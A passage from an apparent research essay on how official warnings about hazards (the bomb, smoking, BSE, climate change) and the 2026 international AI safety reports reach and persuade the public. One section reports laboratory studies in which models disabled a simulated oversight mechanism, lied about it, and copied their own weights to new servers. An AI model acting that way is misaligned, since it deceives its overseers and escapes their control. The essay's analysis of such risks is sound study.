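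Eberhart's surveys are more useful because they show that many people learned a fact from experts without changing the opinions that depended on it. Scientists had said that other countries would soon be able to build the bomb, and most people who gave an answer agreed. Only 2% of the public thought that other countries could never build it. Yet many of the same people argued that the bomb made peace easier to keep because only America had it. Most of those who opposed giving the "secret" to the United Nations had just told the interviewer that it wouldn't stay secret for long.

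Knowing about the danger also didn't make most people anxious. Half said they were not at all worried about the bomb, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Of those who weren't worried, just one in seven said this was because there was no real threat. The others mostly said that worrying was useless, that they were too busy, or that it was someone else's problem. One person Eberhart quotes knew that the bomb could destroy whole cities, but added, "I let the government worry about it." An official warning about AI could easily get the same response, especially if it came with an assurance that a government institute was working on the problem.

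### Smoking

On 11 January 1964, Surgeon General Luther Terry, the American government's leading spokesman on public health, released a report that is probably the most famous official warning about any hazard. Five of the ten experts on his committee were smokers, according to PBS's *This surgeon general's famous report alerted Americans to the deadly dangers*. The committee concluded that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men. American Heritage's *1964 Twenty-five Years Ago* recounts that officials kept the report secret until a carefully staged press conference, to get as much coverage as possible.

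The 1964 report on smoking had a smaller and less simple effect on public belief than the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* suggests. It reports that 44% of Americans believed in 1958 that smoking caused cancer, and that 78% did by 1968. The 1958 figure is a low point in Gallup's long series on whether smoking is "one of the causes of lung cancer", which Duch, Tedin and Williams (2018) collected with other polls in *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking*. The 78% doesn't fit that series, since Gallup still found only 67% in 1969.

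| Gallup survey | Yes | No opinion | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1954 | 39% | 27% | Tobacco companies start a joint campaign (December 1953) |
| June–July 1957 | 50% | 26% | American Cancer Society report |
| July 1958 | 44% | 26% | |
| June 1959 | 55% | 23% | |
| July 1963 | 53% | 25% | Royal College of Physicians report in Britain (1962) |
| March 1964 | 62% | 21% | Surgeon General's report (January) |
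| July 1969 | 67% | 17% | Law requiring warnings on packets (1965) |
| August 1977 | 81% | 9% | End of cigarette advertising on radio and television (1971) |

The most relevant change is the nine-point rise in belief from July 1963 to March 1964. If Gallup's samples behaved like simple random ones, the true rise was probably between about 5½ and 12½ points. The report may well have caused this rise, but it stands out from an earlier one mainly because it lasted. Belief had also risen by 11 points between July 1958 and June 1959, and was back down to 47% by 1962.

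Canada offers only a weak comparison. Gallup found that the share of Canadians holding the same belief rose four points, from 54% in June 1963 to 58% in July 1971, while the American share rose 18 points, from 53% to 71%. On those figures, something particular to the United States would account for 14 points of the American rise. But a much larger Canadian government survey, which asked a slightly different question, found 70% in 1972, and using that figure cuts the difference to two points. Canadians also saw much of the same news, including news of Terry's report, so they would be a poor control group even if the surveys agreed.

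Most Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer well before the report came out. In January 1954, 82% had heard or read the claim, and by June 90% had. After the American Cancer Society's report in 1957, 77% of the public and 82% of smokers said they knew of it, which George Gallup called "a phenomenal figure in polling annals". For a decade, nearly everyone had heard the claim, but only about half believed it. People accepted vaguer claims sooner. In the January 1954 survey, 70% agreed that smoking was harmful, but only 39% linked it to lung cancer.

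#### The campaign to keep doubt alive

The tobacco companies worked to maintain that gap between hearing and believing. In December 1953 their executives met and agreed on a joint strategy with help from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014). They founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and published the "Frank Statement", a nationwide advertisement that professed the industry's commitment to public health. They hired Clarence Cook Little, a respected scientist who was publicly sceptical of the evidence against smoking, to run the committee.

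*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how John Hill, the head of the firm, had persuaded the executives that supporting science would work better than shunning it. The companies could then pay for research that amplified the doubts of the few remaining sceptics. This was easier than proving that cigarettes are safe. A smoker who thinks scientists are still arguing has a reason to put off quitting, even without believing the industry's side.

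Gallup's figures fit this account. The share of Americans with no opinion on whether smoking causes lung cancer was 27% in January 1954 and 25% in July 1963, although the evidence had grown much stronger in between. But nobody knows what the share would have been without the campaign, and smokers also had their own reasons to put off deciding.

Terry's conclusion surprised few specialists. A study group had called smoking an important hazard in 1957, and an earlier Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, had named it in 1959 as the main cause of the rise in lung cancer. The 1964 committee mostly added a method that outsiders could inspect. It set out five criteria for deciding whether smoking caused a disease or was merely associated with it. Officials chose the committee's members so that neither side could easily call them biased, and half of them smoked. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby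 group, dismissed the findings as inconclusive. But such a panel seemed less likely than one that looked biased to condemn cigarettes if they were harmless, so by Bayes' rule its warning was stronger evidence.

#### Belief and behaviour

People evidently believed the 1964 warning about smoking and went on smoking. Many smokers quit in January and February and started again in March, according to an article in American Heritage, even though Gallup found belief that March at its highest level up to then. Cigarette sales reached new records in 1965 and 1966. Early news about cancer ten years before had also led to a 6% drop in cigarette consumption, as *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* notes, followed by a rise.

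People may also have become less sure for a while that smoking was harmful. In another set of surveys that Duch and colleagues collected, the share who strongly agreed that it harmed health fell from 57% in the autumn of 1964 to 50% in the spring of 1966, then rose to 70% in 1970. The share who agreed at all, strongly or not, was about the same in 1966 as in 1964.

The lasting fall in smoking came later. In *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*, Blizzard uses Gallup data to show that the share of Americans who smoked stayed between 40% and 45% from 1944 to 1972, then fell from 43% to 28% by 1989. Cigarette advertising had ended on radio and television in 1971, and restrictions on smoking in aircraft and public places soon followed. Blizzard thinks that limits on marketing and on where people could smoke may have achieved more than education did. But the report may have reduced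 smoking partly by prompting such measures. Congress ordered warnings on packets the year after it came out, and if the report helped to bring that about, it deserves some credit for the warnings' effect.

### Mad cow disease

Vets identified BSE (bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or "mad cow disease") in cattle in 1986. For years, British ministers and officials told the public that beef was safe to eat. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people, as a new variant of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease.

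Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led a three-person inquiry into mad cow disease (BSE) that took 30 months. Its 16-volume report, published in October 2000, found that the government had not lied and that officials had believed the risk to humans was remote. But they "did not trust the public to adopt as sanguine an attitude", according to The Independent's *Portrait of a nation fed a diet of reassurances*. So they repeated that beef was safe without explaining how BSE might reach people, The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers* reported. Phillips said that the object of this policy "was sedation", a remark an MP quoted in a later parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2001).

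The BSE inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. It concluded that after the announcement in March 1996 "the public felt that they had been betrayed", and that confidence in what the government said about risk was "a further casualty of BSE". Hansard (2000) records these findings in the government's first response to the report.

Bayes' rule suggests why the damage could spread to unrelated risks. Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 20% chance that a new food is dangerous. If she thinks officials would call it safe 95% of the time when it is safe, and only 10% of the time when it isn't, their reassurance should lower her estimate to under 3%. But if she learns from BSE that officials who want to avoid a panic would call a dangerous food safe 90% of the time, the same reassurance should lower her estimate only from 20% to 19%. It would barely change her estimate even if the officials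 were right about the food and she didn't think anyone was lying to her.

The evidence on trust rests on a judgement about the public mood, not on a poll series like Gallup's on smoking, so it is weaker than the inquiry's authority might suggest. The announcement also brought news of deaths, for which some people would probably have blamed the government even if it had been open throughout. British voters had many other reasons to distrust their government in the mid-1990s.

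The inquiry advised more openness about uncertainty. According to The Independent's *Public misled over BSE*, it said that expert committees should not water down their risk assessments for fear of causing alarm, and that "uncertainty can justify action". Phillips discussed open communication again in a Royal Society lecture, summarised in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *The BSE Inquiry* (2001). This advice is hard to follow with AI. An institute that finds no dangerous capability in a model has usually learned only that its testers could not find one in the time they had. If a minister reports this as "the model is safe", a later accident could damage belief in all the institute's other findings, including its warnings.

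### Climate change

The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up through the UN in 1988, are the closest precedent for the international reports on AI. IPCC scientists review existing research and publish a full assessment every six or seven years. If such reports strongly affected the public, concern about climate change should follow the scientific findings to some extent.

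In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, the sociologist Brulle and two colleagues analysed US surveys from 2002 to 2010. They found that scientific information had a minimal effect on public concern, while cues from political elites and the state of the economy had the largest effects. In 2017, Brulle and one of those colleagues, Jason Carmichael, extended the analysis by combining 74 surveys into a quarterly index of concern that ran to the end of 2013. They compared the index with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, elite cues and campaigning by advocacy groups. They measured elite cues by scoring whether statements supported or opposed climate science and climate action.

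Elite cues and advocacy again had clear effects on concern, and scientific information had none. Media coverage also mattered, but the amount of coverage depended largely on elite cues and the economy. The number of climate articles in the journal *Nature* made no significant difference to it. This makes it hard to count the press as a separate route by which a scientific report reaches the public.

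This result is uncertain. Carmichael and Brulle had only 52 quarterly observations for a model with many variables, and they warn that it is probably over-fitted, so it may partly describe chance patterns in the data. The IPCC released one full assessment in that period, in 2007, and the first part of another in 2013, so there were few chances to detect an effect. The findings on extreme weather were also inconsistent, with no effect in the study that ended in 2010 but some effect in the longer one.

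A national average can also hide opposite or unequal reactions. In another 2017 study, Carmichael, Brulle and a colleague analyzed Democrats and Republicans separately from 2001 to 2014. The spread of scientific information, including major reports, raised concern among Democrats but had no effect on concern among Republicans. Republicans became less concerned when liberal media presented them with opposing views. So the reports may have had an effect, but only on people whose party already accepted the science.

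#### Telling people that scientists agree

Experiments can separate a message's effect from the effects of other events. The message psychologists have studied most is that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. People usually guess a lower figure, so the message can correct their estimate. It also avoids the IPCC's probability terms, such as "very likely", which readers often interpret differently than the scientists intended.

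The largest international test, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), randomly assigned 10,527 people, recruited mostly through social media, to three groups of about 3,500. One group read the 97% message. Another read the same message plus a statement that 88% of climate experts call climate change a crisis. A control group read neither. The table gives the effect of the 97% message in standard deviations and shows where the average person who read it would rank among 100 people from the control group, if answers follow a bell curve.

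| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message | Average reader stands above |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68 of 100 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54 of 100 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52 of 100 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52 of 100 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51 of 100 |

If the message had no effect, the average reader would rank above 50 of 100 people. The message therefore substantially corrected people's idea of what scientists think but changed their own views only a little, and there was slightly more evidence against an effect on support for action than for one. Earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found much the same pattern.

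The message did not backfire among right-leaning people or those who distrusted climate scientists. Both groups corrected their estimates of the consensus more than others did, apparently because their first guesses were further off. This is more encouraging than an earlier American finding that such information backfired among a small number of distrustful conservatives. But the participants were mostly young and urban, and 68% had degrees, so the sceptics among them may not have been typical.

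Adding the 88% figure did not further increase worry, support for action or belief in a crisis. One possible reason is that people's average guess was already 84%. The researchers also suggest that 88% may not be high enough to persuade, since other studies show that even a little perceived disagreement among scientists can weaken a message. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but if the second is, it would be harder to communicate the larger risks of AI by citing expert agreement.

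These experiments are consistent with the American surveys, because an effect this small on the few people who read any one message would not show up in a national index of concern.

### What recurs, and where AI differs

Some conditions recur across these cases, but four cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes. Belief changed most over smoking, where officials kept repeating one clear claim that fitted into a headline. By 1990, 94% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. Institutions also carried the claim to people who would never open a report, for example by printing it on cigarette packets. The law helped the Smyth Report in a similar way, by making its version of events the only one that insiders could safely tell.

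Personal relevance probably mattered too. A smoker could apply Terry's warning to himself, whereas people in 1946 could do nothing about the bomb and mostly left it to the government. If the same holds for AI, warnings about a person's job or a child's use of chatbots would get more attention than warnings about catastrophe, even where officials consider catastrophe more important. Organised opposition didn't stop Americans from accepting that smoking causes cancer, but it may have delayed their acceptance by years. On climate change, opposition from one party's leaders seems to have kept many of their voters from responding to the science at all.

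AI is a harder subject than any of these, partly because it changes faster. Cigarettes in 1977 were much like cigarettes in 1954, so Gallup could keep asking the same question and officials could keep giving the same answer. A claim about what AI models can do may be out of date within months, so officials have to revise it to stay accurate, which may make them look indecisive. They could repeat a more general claim, such as that capabilities are growing faster than safeguards, but the smoking polls suggest that people can accept a general warning for years before they accept the specific danger.

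Experts also disagree about AI's largest risks, including whether people could lose control of it, so no official body can honestly announce a 97% consensus on them. An official body could announce a consensus on narrower findings, such as that several institutes independently got a certain model to help with a cyberattack. That would be closer to the kind of claim that changed public belief about smoking, though the public would still have to decide how much the finding matters.

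The last difference is who holds the evidence. Epidemiologists could compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers without the tobacco companies' help. AISI needs developers to give it access to their models, and a company may use its most capable models internally for months before anyone outside can test them. Many AI companies, unlike the tobacco firms, publicly warn about their own products, but they still decide much of what outsiders can check. Smyth's readers were in a similar position, since the facts they read were accurate but they had no way of knowing how much had been left out.

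## How much of an official report reaches the public, and in what form?

Most people who learn anything from an official AI report learn it secondhand. The writers condense the full text into a summary, a press office picks a few points from that, a reporter turns them into a story, and a reader repeats a line or two to a friend. With the two international syntheses of 2026, we can follow one subject, the chance that people lose control of AI, through most of these steps. We compare only a handful of news stories, which can show how a claim changes along the way but not how often.

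### Doubts that the writers dropped themselves

In the February edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues spend eight pages on loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They write that expert opinion on how likely this is "varies greatly". Some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Loss of control would require an AI system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity.

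The laboratory evidence they describe is mixed. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about doing so. In at least one study, researchers presented a model with what appeared to be its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it copied them to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power.

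The executive summary has one paragraph on loss of control. It keeps the definition and the judgement that current systems lack the necessary capabilities, but omits the three conditions and the disagreement among experts, although it does mention the disagreement among economists about jobs. A separate page of key developments leaves out loss of control and mentions only that safety testing has become harder. A minister who read only these pages would have missed the most important hedge, which was lost before any journalist covered the report.

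Five months later the UN panel used stronger language. It described reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems as "lacking", and said the risk of losing control grows "significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act. The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, and its report closes with seven examples of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. These include jobs, the environment and biological weapons, but not loss of control. The panel also did not set out the dispute described in the February edition, or judge whether current systems could escape control.

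Bengio led both projects, so the panel must have known about the dispute. New evidence may explain part of the change, since the UN figures run to May 2026 and the February report stopped at December 2025. Haste may explain some of it too. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, said at the launch that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations transcript. She also called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different countries had to agree on every finding. If she is right, the report understates what some of them fear. But the members should have found it relatively easy to agree that experts disagree.

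### From press release to news story

A sentence that isn't in the UN report dominated much of its coverage. It comes from the United Nations press release, in which Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. This is a much bigger claim than the panel's statement that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions, since an agent that ignores an instruction may do nothing worse than delete the wrong file. The panel also wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but the wording about a missing guarantee against catastrophe is Bengio's.

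Le Poidevin's Reuters story quoted him accurately and at length, but its opening sentence attributed the warning to the panel. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* presented the warning as the assessment's "startling conclusion" and gave the report's date as 6 July, five days too late. The Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw, whose reporter had asked the co-chairs a question at the launch, opened with a third version.

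| Where it appeared | Who gives the warning | What nobody can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | The panel | That AI agents will not violate instructions |
| Press release | Bengio | That AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase |
| Reuters, opening sentence | The panel | That AI will not cause catastrophic harm |
| eWeek | The panel, as its conclusion | That AI will not cause catastrophic harm |
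| Rudaw, opening sentence | Scientists advising the UN | That AI will remain under human control |

These steps are understandable, since Bengio does co-chair the panel and his own quotation made the substitution easy. The more serious problem is that Rudaw's opening says the scientists "found that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down". The panel was reviewing other people's laboratory experiments and ran no tests itself, and Rudaw mentions the controlled setting only later in the story. Someone who stopped after the first paragraph could easily think that a system already in use had resisted being shut down.

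A statistic changed in a similar way. The panel cited one study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can finish had been doubling every four to seven months. At the launch, Bengio spoke of technical progress "doubling every few months according to some metrics". Reuters reported that AI's "task complexity" was doubling every four to seven months. It left out that the figure came from a single study of software tasks, and it replaced length with complexity, although a task can take a person all day simply because it is tedious. Reuters also reported that the panel "foresees" self-improving AI, although the panel had listed it under "possible" future trajectories. This second change is partly excusable, because the panel's own summary of that chapter had already dropped the word "possible".

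Other outlets were more cautious. In Hong Kong, The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* put the benefits first. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), on the February report, opened by describing the course of AI development as "deeply uncertain". It said that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control and that there was too little evidence to show when they might. Like the executive summary, it left out the split among experts. It also listed the environment among the report's subjects, although Bengio and colleagues had dropped environmental impacts from that edition to narrow its scope.

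Shortening a finding can make it sound either worse or milder. In Germany, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* says, in effect, that AI systems have become better at working autonomously, "although the risk of loss of control still exists". On its own, that suggests a danger from today's systems, which Bengio and colleagues had ruled out. Australia's Department of Industry, in its list of the report's main findings, gives "provide misleading information" as its example of AI malfunctions. Readers couldn't tell from this example that the same category includes scenarios that some experts think could end in human extinction.

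### Findings that disappeared

The report is 46 pages long, not counting its references. The Reuters story on it has fewer than 500 words, roughly 80 of them about an unrelated new commission. The story leaves out most of the report's findings, including an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their pictures turned into sexualised deepfakes, and deaths linked to chatbots that agree with whatever a user believes. It also leaves out the finding that AI serves most of the world's 7,000 languages badly or not at all. The panel gave the example of a machine translation into Tigrinya, which is spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that described the intravenous antibiotics patients had received as insecticides.

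These harms have already happened, and the evidence for them is more direct than the evidence for a future catastrophe. Someone who read only the Reuters story could become more worried about losing control of AI without learning about the abuse of children's photographs. News values probably explain much of this omission. "Catastrophic harm" is a short phrase for a new, global threat, whereas the translation error takes a paragraph to explain and affects people outside the audience of most news outlets that buy Reuters stories.

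Reuters reported that AI's effect on jobs remains unclear but left out the evidence behind that conclusion. The panel had cited a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and almost no effect in Danish data. Readers who see only "unclear" can't tell whether nobody has studied the question or good studies conflict. The story did include the less dramatic point that safety checks often depend on whatever test data companies choose to disclose.

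Specialists argued instead about the panel's vocabulary. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that it describes what AI systems do and hides the people who build them. The article objects to the co-chairs' statement, in their introductory letter, that humans "do not control these systems", and says that the people responsible for the harms are effectively absent from the report. That goes too far, since the panel wrote that many decisions about safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". But the criticism is a reminder that a report's wording can influence debate even where nobody remembers its findings.

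### Can the world no longer say it did not know?

At the launch, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know". The line contains no information about AI, but UN News (2026) quoted it prominently. Ressa repeated it a few minutes later and then went further, calling the report "the moment the world stops being able to say it didn't know".

Guterres said that the assessment was going to every government that morning, and they were due to discuss it in Geneva the following week, so each government knew that the others had it. Understanding the assessment is harder than getting a copy. The panel's report cites a UN finding that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. It adds that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to follow rapid changes in the technology.

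Ressa's statement can't be literally true as a description of what the public knows, because, according to the same report, a quarter of the world's population is offline. *UN report finds United Nations reports are not widely read* (Nichols, 2025) gives Guterres's figures for UN reports in general. The secretariat produced 1,100 reports in a year, and the top 5% were downloaded more than 5,500 times each. One in five had fewer than 1,000 downloads, and Guterres added that "downloading doesn't necessarily mean reading."

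Most of those 1,100 reports are routine papers for diplomats, so the AI panel's report was probably downloaded far more often. Even a hundred times the threshold for the top 5% would be only 550,000 downloads, or one for every 15,000 people alive. Official counts would miss some readers, because other websites host copies, but would include people who opened the file without reading it. Whatever the true number, almost everyone who knows anything about the report must have learned it from the news or from someone else.

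A better measure of reach than downloads would therefore combine the number of news stories, the size of their audiences, and a survey asking people whether they had heard of the report and what they thought was in it. Without the survey, we can't tell from polls that show no change in opinion whether the warning failed to convince people or never reached them. Officials would need better evidence or a more trusted messenger if it failed to convince people, but only more publicity if it never reached them.

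Ressa didn't seem to think publication was enough either. She told reporters at the briefing that if governments did nothing, "you then have to bring it to the people." Later she said that careful, hedged warnings are "quiet by nature" and lose to louder ones.

### What happens when people pass a warning on

The last retelling happens in conversation and leaves few records, so psychologists have recreated it in experiments. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, and arranged them in 14 chains. The first person in each chain read four articles, about 1,500 words in all, that balanced the dangers and advantages of a technology. Seven chains read about nuclear energy, which many people dread, and seven about food additives, which worry people less. The first person then wrote a message for the second, who read only that message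 and wrote one for the third, and so on through eight positions.

The original content didn't last. In the nuclear chains, a statement had a 37% chance of vanishing at each step and a 43% chance of being distorted, and the rates for food additives were similar. If a 37% loss applied equally and independently to every statement, only 16% of them would survive four rewrites:

(1 − 0.37)⁴ ≈ 0.16.

A full report also goes through four rewrites to become a headline if it passes through a summary, a press release and a news story. Nobody has shown that professionals lose content at the same rate as volunteers writing from memory or a short message, and journalists can go back to the source. But unlike the volunteers, many news outlets copy a single wire story, as an American radio station's website did with the one from Reuters, so all their readers miss any qualification that the wire story drops.

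The messages also became more negative. Across all positions, 74% of the positive or negative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. When the message someone read was ten percentage points more negative, the one they wrote was nearly six points more negative, after allowing for their prior knowledge and their initial view of the risk. Participants who knew more about the subject wrote less negative messages. Taking part also raised people's estimates of the risk by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale.

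Jagiello and Hills reported that negativity rose along the nuclear chains but not significantly along the food chains, and they linked the difference to dread. But when they tested directly whether the two trends differed, the difference was not significant. There is good evidence that messages about nuclear energy were more negative overall, but not that their negativity rose faster.

#### Why the balanced facts did little

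Each chain split in two at the sixth position. One branch continued as before. In the other, the sixth person read both the fifth person's message and the original balanced articles, rather like someone who hears an alarming rumour about AI and then looks up the official report.

The articles made people more accurate. Across both subjects, the distortion rate at that step was 20% for people who saw the articles and 61% for those who didn't. People who saw them also added far more new statements. But in the nuclear chains, their messages weren't significantly less negative than those from people who had seen only the rumour, and both groups' messages were more negative than the ones written at the start. Readers apparently took better facts from the articles but still chose mostly negative ones.

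Jagiello and Hills suggest that fear affects how people interpret later information, so a frightened reader finds new reasons for fear even in a balanced text. The balanced text may also have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to detect. There were only seven nuclear chains, so the crucial comparison involved seven messages in each branch. The experiment therefore shows that balanced facts didn't restore the original balance, but not that they had no effect on it. Even the failure to restore balance is unwelcome for an office that plans to correct bad coverage by pointing people to the full report.

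### Do readers understand hedges, and do hedges cost trust?

Readers can misunderstand a hedge even when it survives all the rewriting. The IPCC gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely", for example, means a chance of more than 90%, and "very unlikely" means less than 10%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested these words on 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from a climate report and estimated the probabilities that its authors had in mind.

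In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the scientists intended, so they read "very likely" as less probable than it was meant to be and "very unlikely" as more probable. Printing the numerical range next to the words reduced this gap but did not eliminate it. An earlier American experiment by Budescu and two colleagues found that people's readings also varied with their politics and their views on climate change, but the benefit of adding numbers did not depend on either.

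If readers interpret words about AI in the same way, hedges would make improbable disasters sound more likely and well-established findings sound less certain. The UN panel's statement that current trends "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" is even more open to interpretation than the climate panel's terms, because nobody has assigned a number to "may". One reader could reasonably take it to mean a 1% chance and another a 50% chance.

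Officials sometimes leave uncertainty out because they expect it to damage trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants saw figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming with either no mention of uncertainty, a numerical range, or a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

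This is reassuring for a claim like "doubling every four to seven months", which already contains its range. Loss of control is a harder case because experts disagree about whether it could happen at all, and no range could honestly summarize that disagreement. Visible disagreement can weaken a message, as it seems to with climate change, so the drop in trust may be larger here than the small one van der Bles and colleagues measured.

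An official assessment needs hedges to describe loss of control accurately, but anyone who summarizes or reports on it can cut them and still have a grammatical sentence. "In laboratory settings" and "one study" were the first to be cut, and the sentences read better without them. Others will remove the qualifications even if the assessment's writers keep them all, but writers who remove them in advance give up some of the accuracy that distinguishes an official assessment from other warnings.

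A press release could make a report's hedges harder to cut by putting the main uncertainty in the chair's own words, because reporters are reluctant to edit inside quotation marks. Reuters, for example, dropped Bengio's condition, "as capabilities continue to increase", from its opening sentence but kept it in the quotation. The release could instead state the uncertainty as a finding: "Experts disagree about whether AI could escape human control, and today's systems can't." That sentence is short enough for a wire story and faithful to the February report, but it would make a much duller headline than the one about catastrophic harm, and some editors would not run it.

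## Do warnings about AI change minds, and does it matter who gives them?

A warning that gets through summaries and headlines intact may still not change the reader's opinion. Researchers can test this step separately by showing people the warning directly, whether or not the news would have carried it. Nobody has yet published such a test using a real official assessment of AI. The closest studies used news headlines, a lecture, campaign slogans and invented social media posts. They measured people's reactions immediately, and none reports a follow-up with the same people months later.

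### Stories about catastrophe

Critics often complain that warnings about human extinction distract people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All the participants were American except for half of those in the second experiment, who were British. They were randomly assigned to read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms, or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would be similar in all three sets.

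The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A quarter of a point is about 6% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Participants rated how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each outcome, so a higher rating may only mean that they found a catastrophe easier to imagine.

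Reading about catastrophe did not consistently reduce worry about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction, but there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Throughout the third experiment, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe. Reuters left the sexualised deepfakes of children out of its story on the UN panel's report. If these results hold outside the laboratory, people who read that story probably kept whatever worries they already had about such harms.

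People may also trust an advance less when it involves AI. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, gave 1,491 members of a nationally representative American panel three short texts, on language, medicine and dating. A randomly chosen group read about advances in AI, and the rest read about advances in the same fields that didn't involve AI. People trusted the AI advances less, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in dating. Fear explained the gap best for language, where the text described the models behind ChatGPT. None of the texts was a warning, and no group went without a text, so the study doesn't show that news about AI lowers trust in it. It does suggest that people's reactions depend on what the AI is for, which a report on general-purpose AI can't specify.

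A lecture at Harvard in March 2026 seems to have had a much larger effect. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed it with Greg Kestin, a member of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, the two men asked the audience how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies go on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

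The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median could jump 20 points if the middle respondent moved up one range. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and 6 went down.

People who had heard least about the subject changed their views most. The average rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard only a little before, by 10 among those who had heard a moderate amount, and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Among ten self-described experts, nobody went up and two went down. This is roughly what we would expect from Bayes' rule, because an argument someone has already heard is not new evidence.

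These results don't show that the general public would respond the same way. Before Soares spoke, 93% of those surveyed agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Only about half of attendees answered both surveys. There was no control group, and people who have just spent an hour with a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. Soares was also one of the two people who measured the talk's effect.

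#### Where opinion has room to move

In July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that between 84% and 87% of Republicans, Democrats and independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Warnings may therefore do little to increase the share of people who think AI is risky. They could still change how serious people think the risk is, or which risk they have in mind. A researcher who asked only whether AI was risky would probably find no effect and might wrongly conclude that nobody had listened.

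People's views on narrower questions can change a lot. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) asked 2,142 Americans whether AI would be good or bad for the environment, on a scale from −100 to 100. The control group, which had read nothing, averaged 8.5, close to neutral. Reading a short text about the energy AI consumes lowered the average by 29 points, and reading one about the energy it could save raised it by 21. Readers of either text felt less well informed about the subject than the control group did, perhaps because they hadn't realized how much there was to know. At Harvard, by contrast, people became more confident in their estimates.

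The negative text had a much smaller effect on policy views, raising support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by about 5 points on a scale of the same length. The experiments on the climate consensus found a similar pattern. But the negative text also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity in general by about 10 points, even though it was only about the environment.

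### Believing a warning and acting on it

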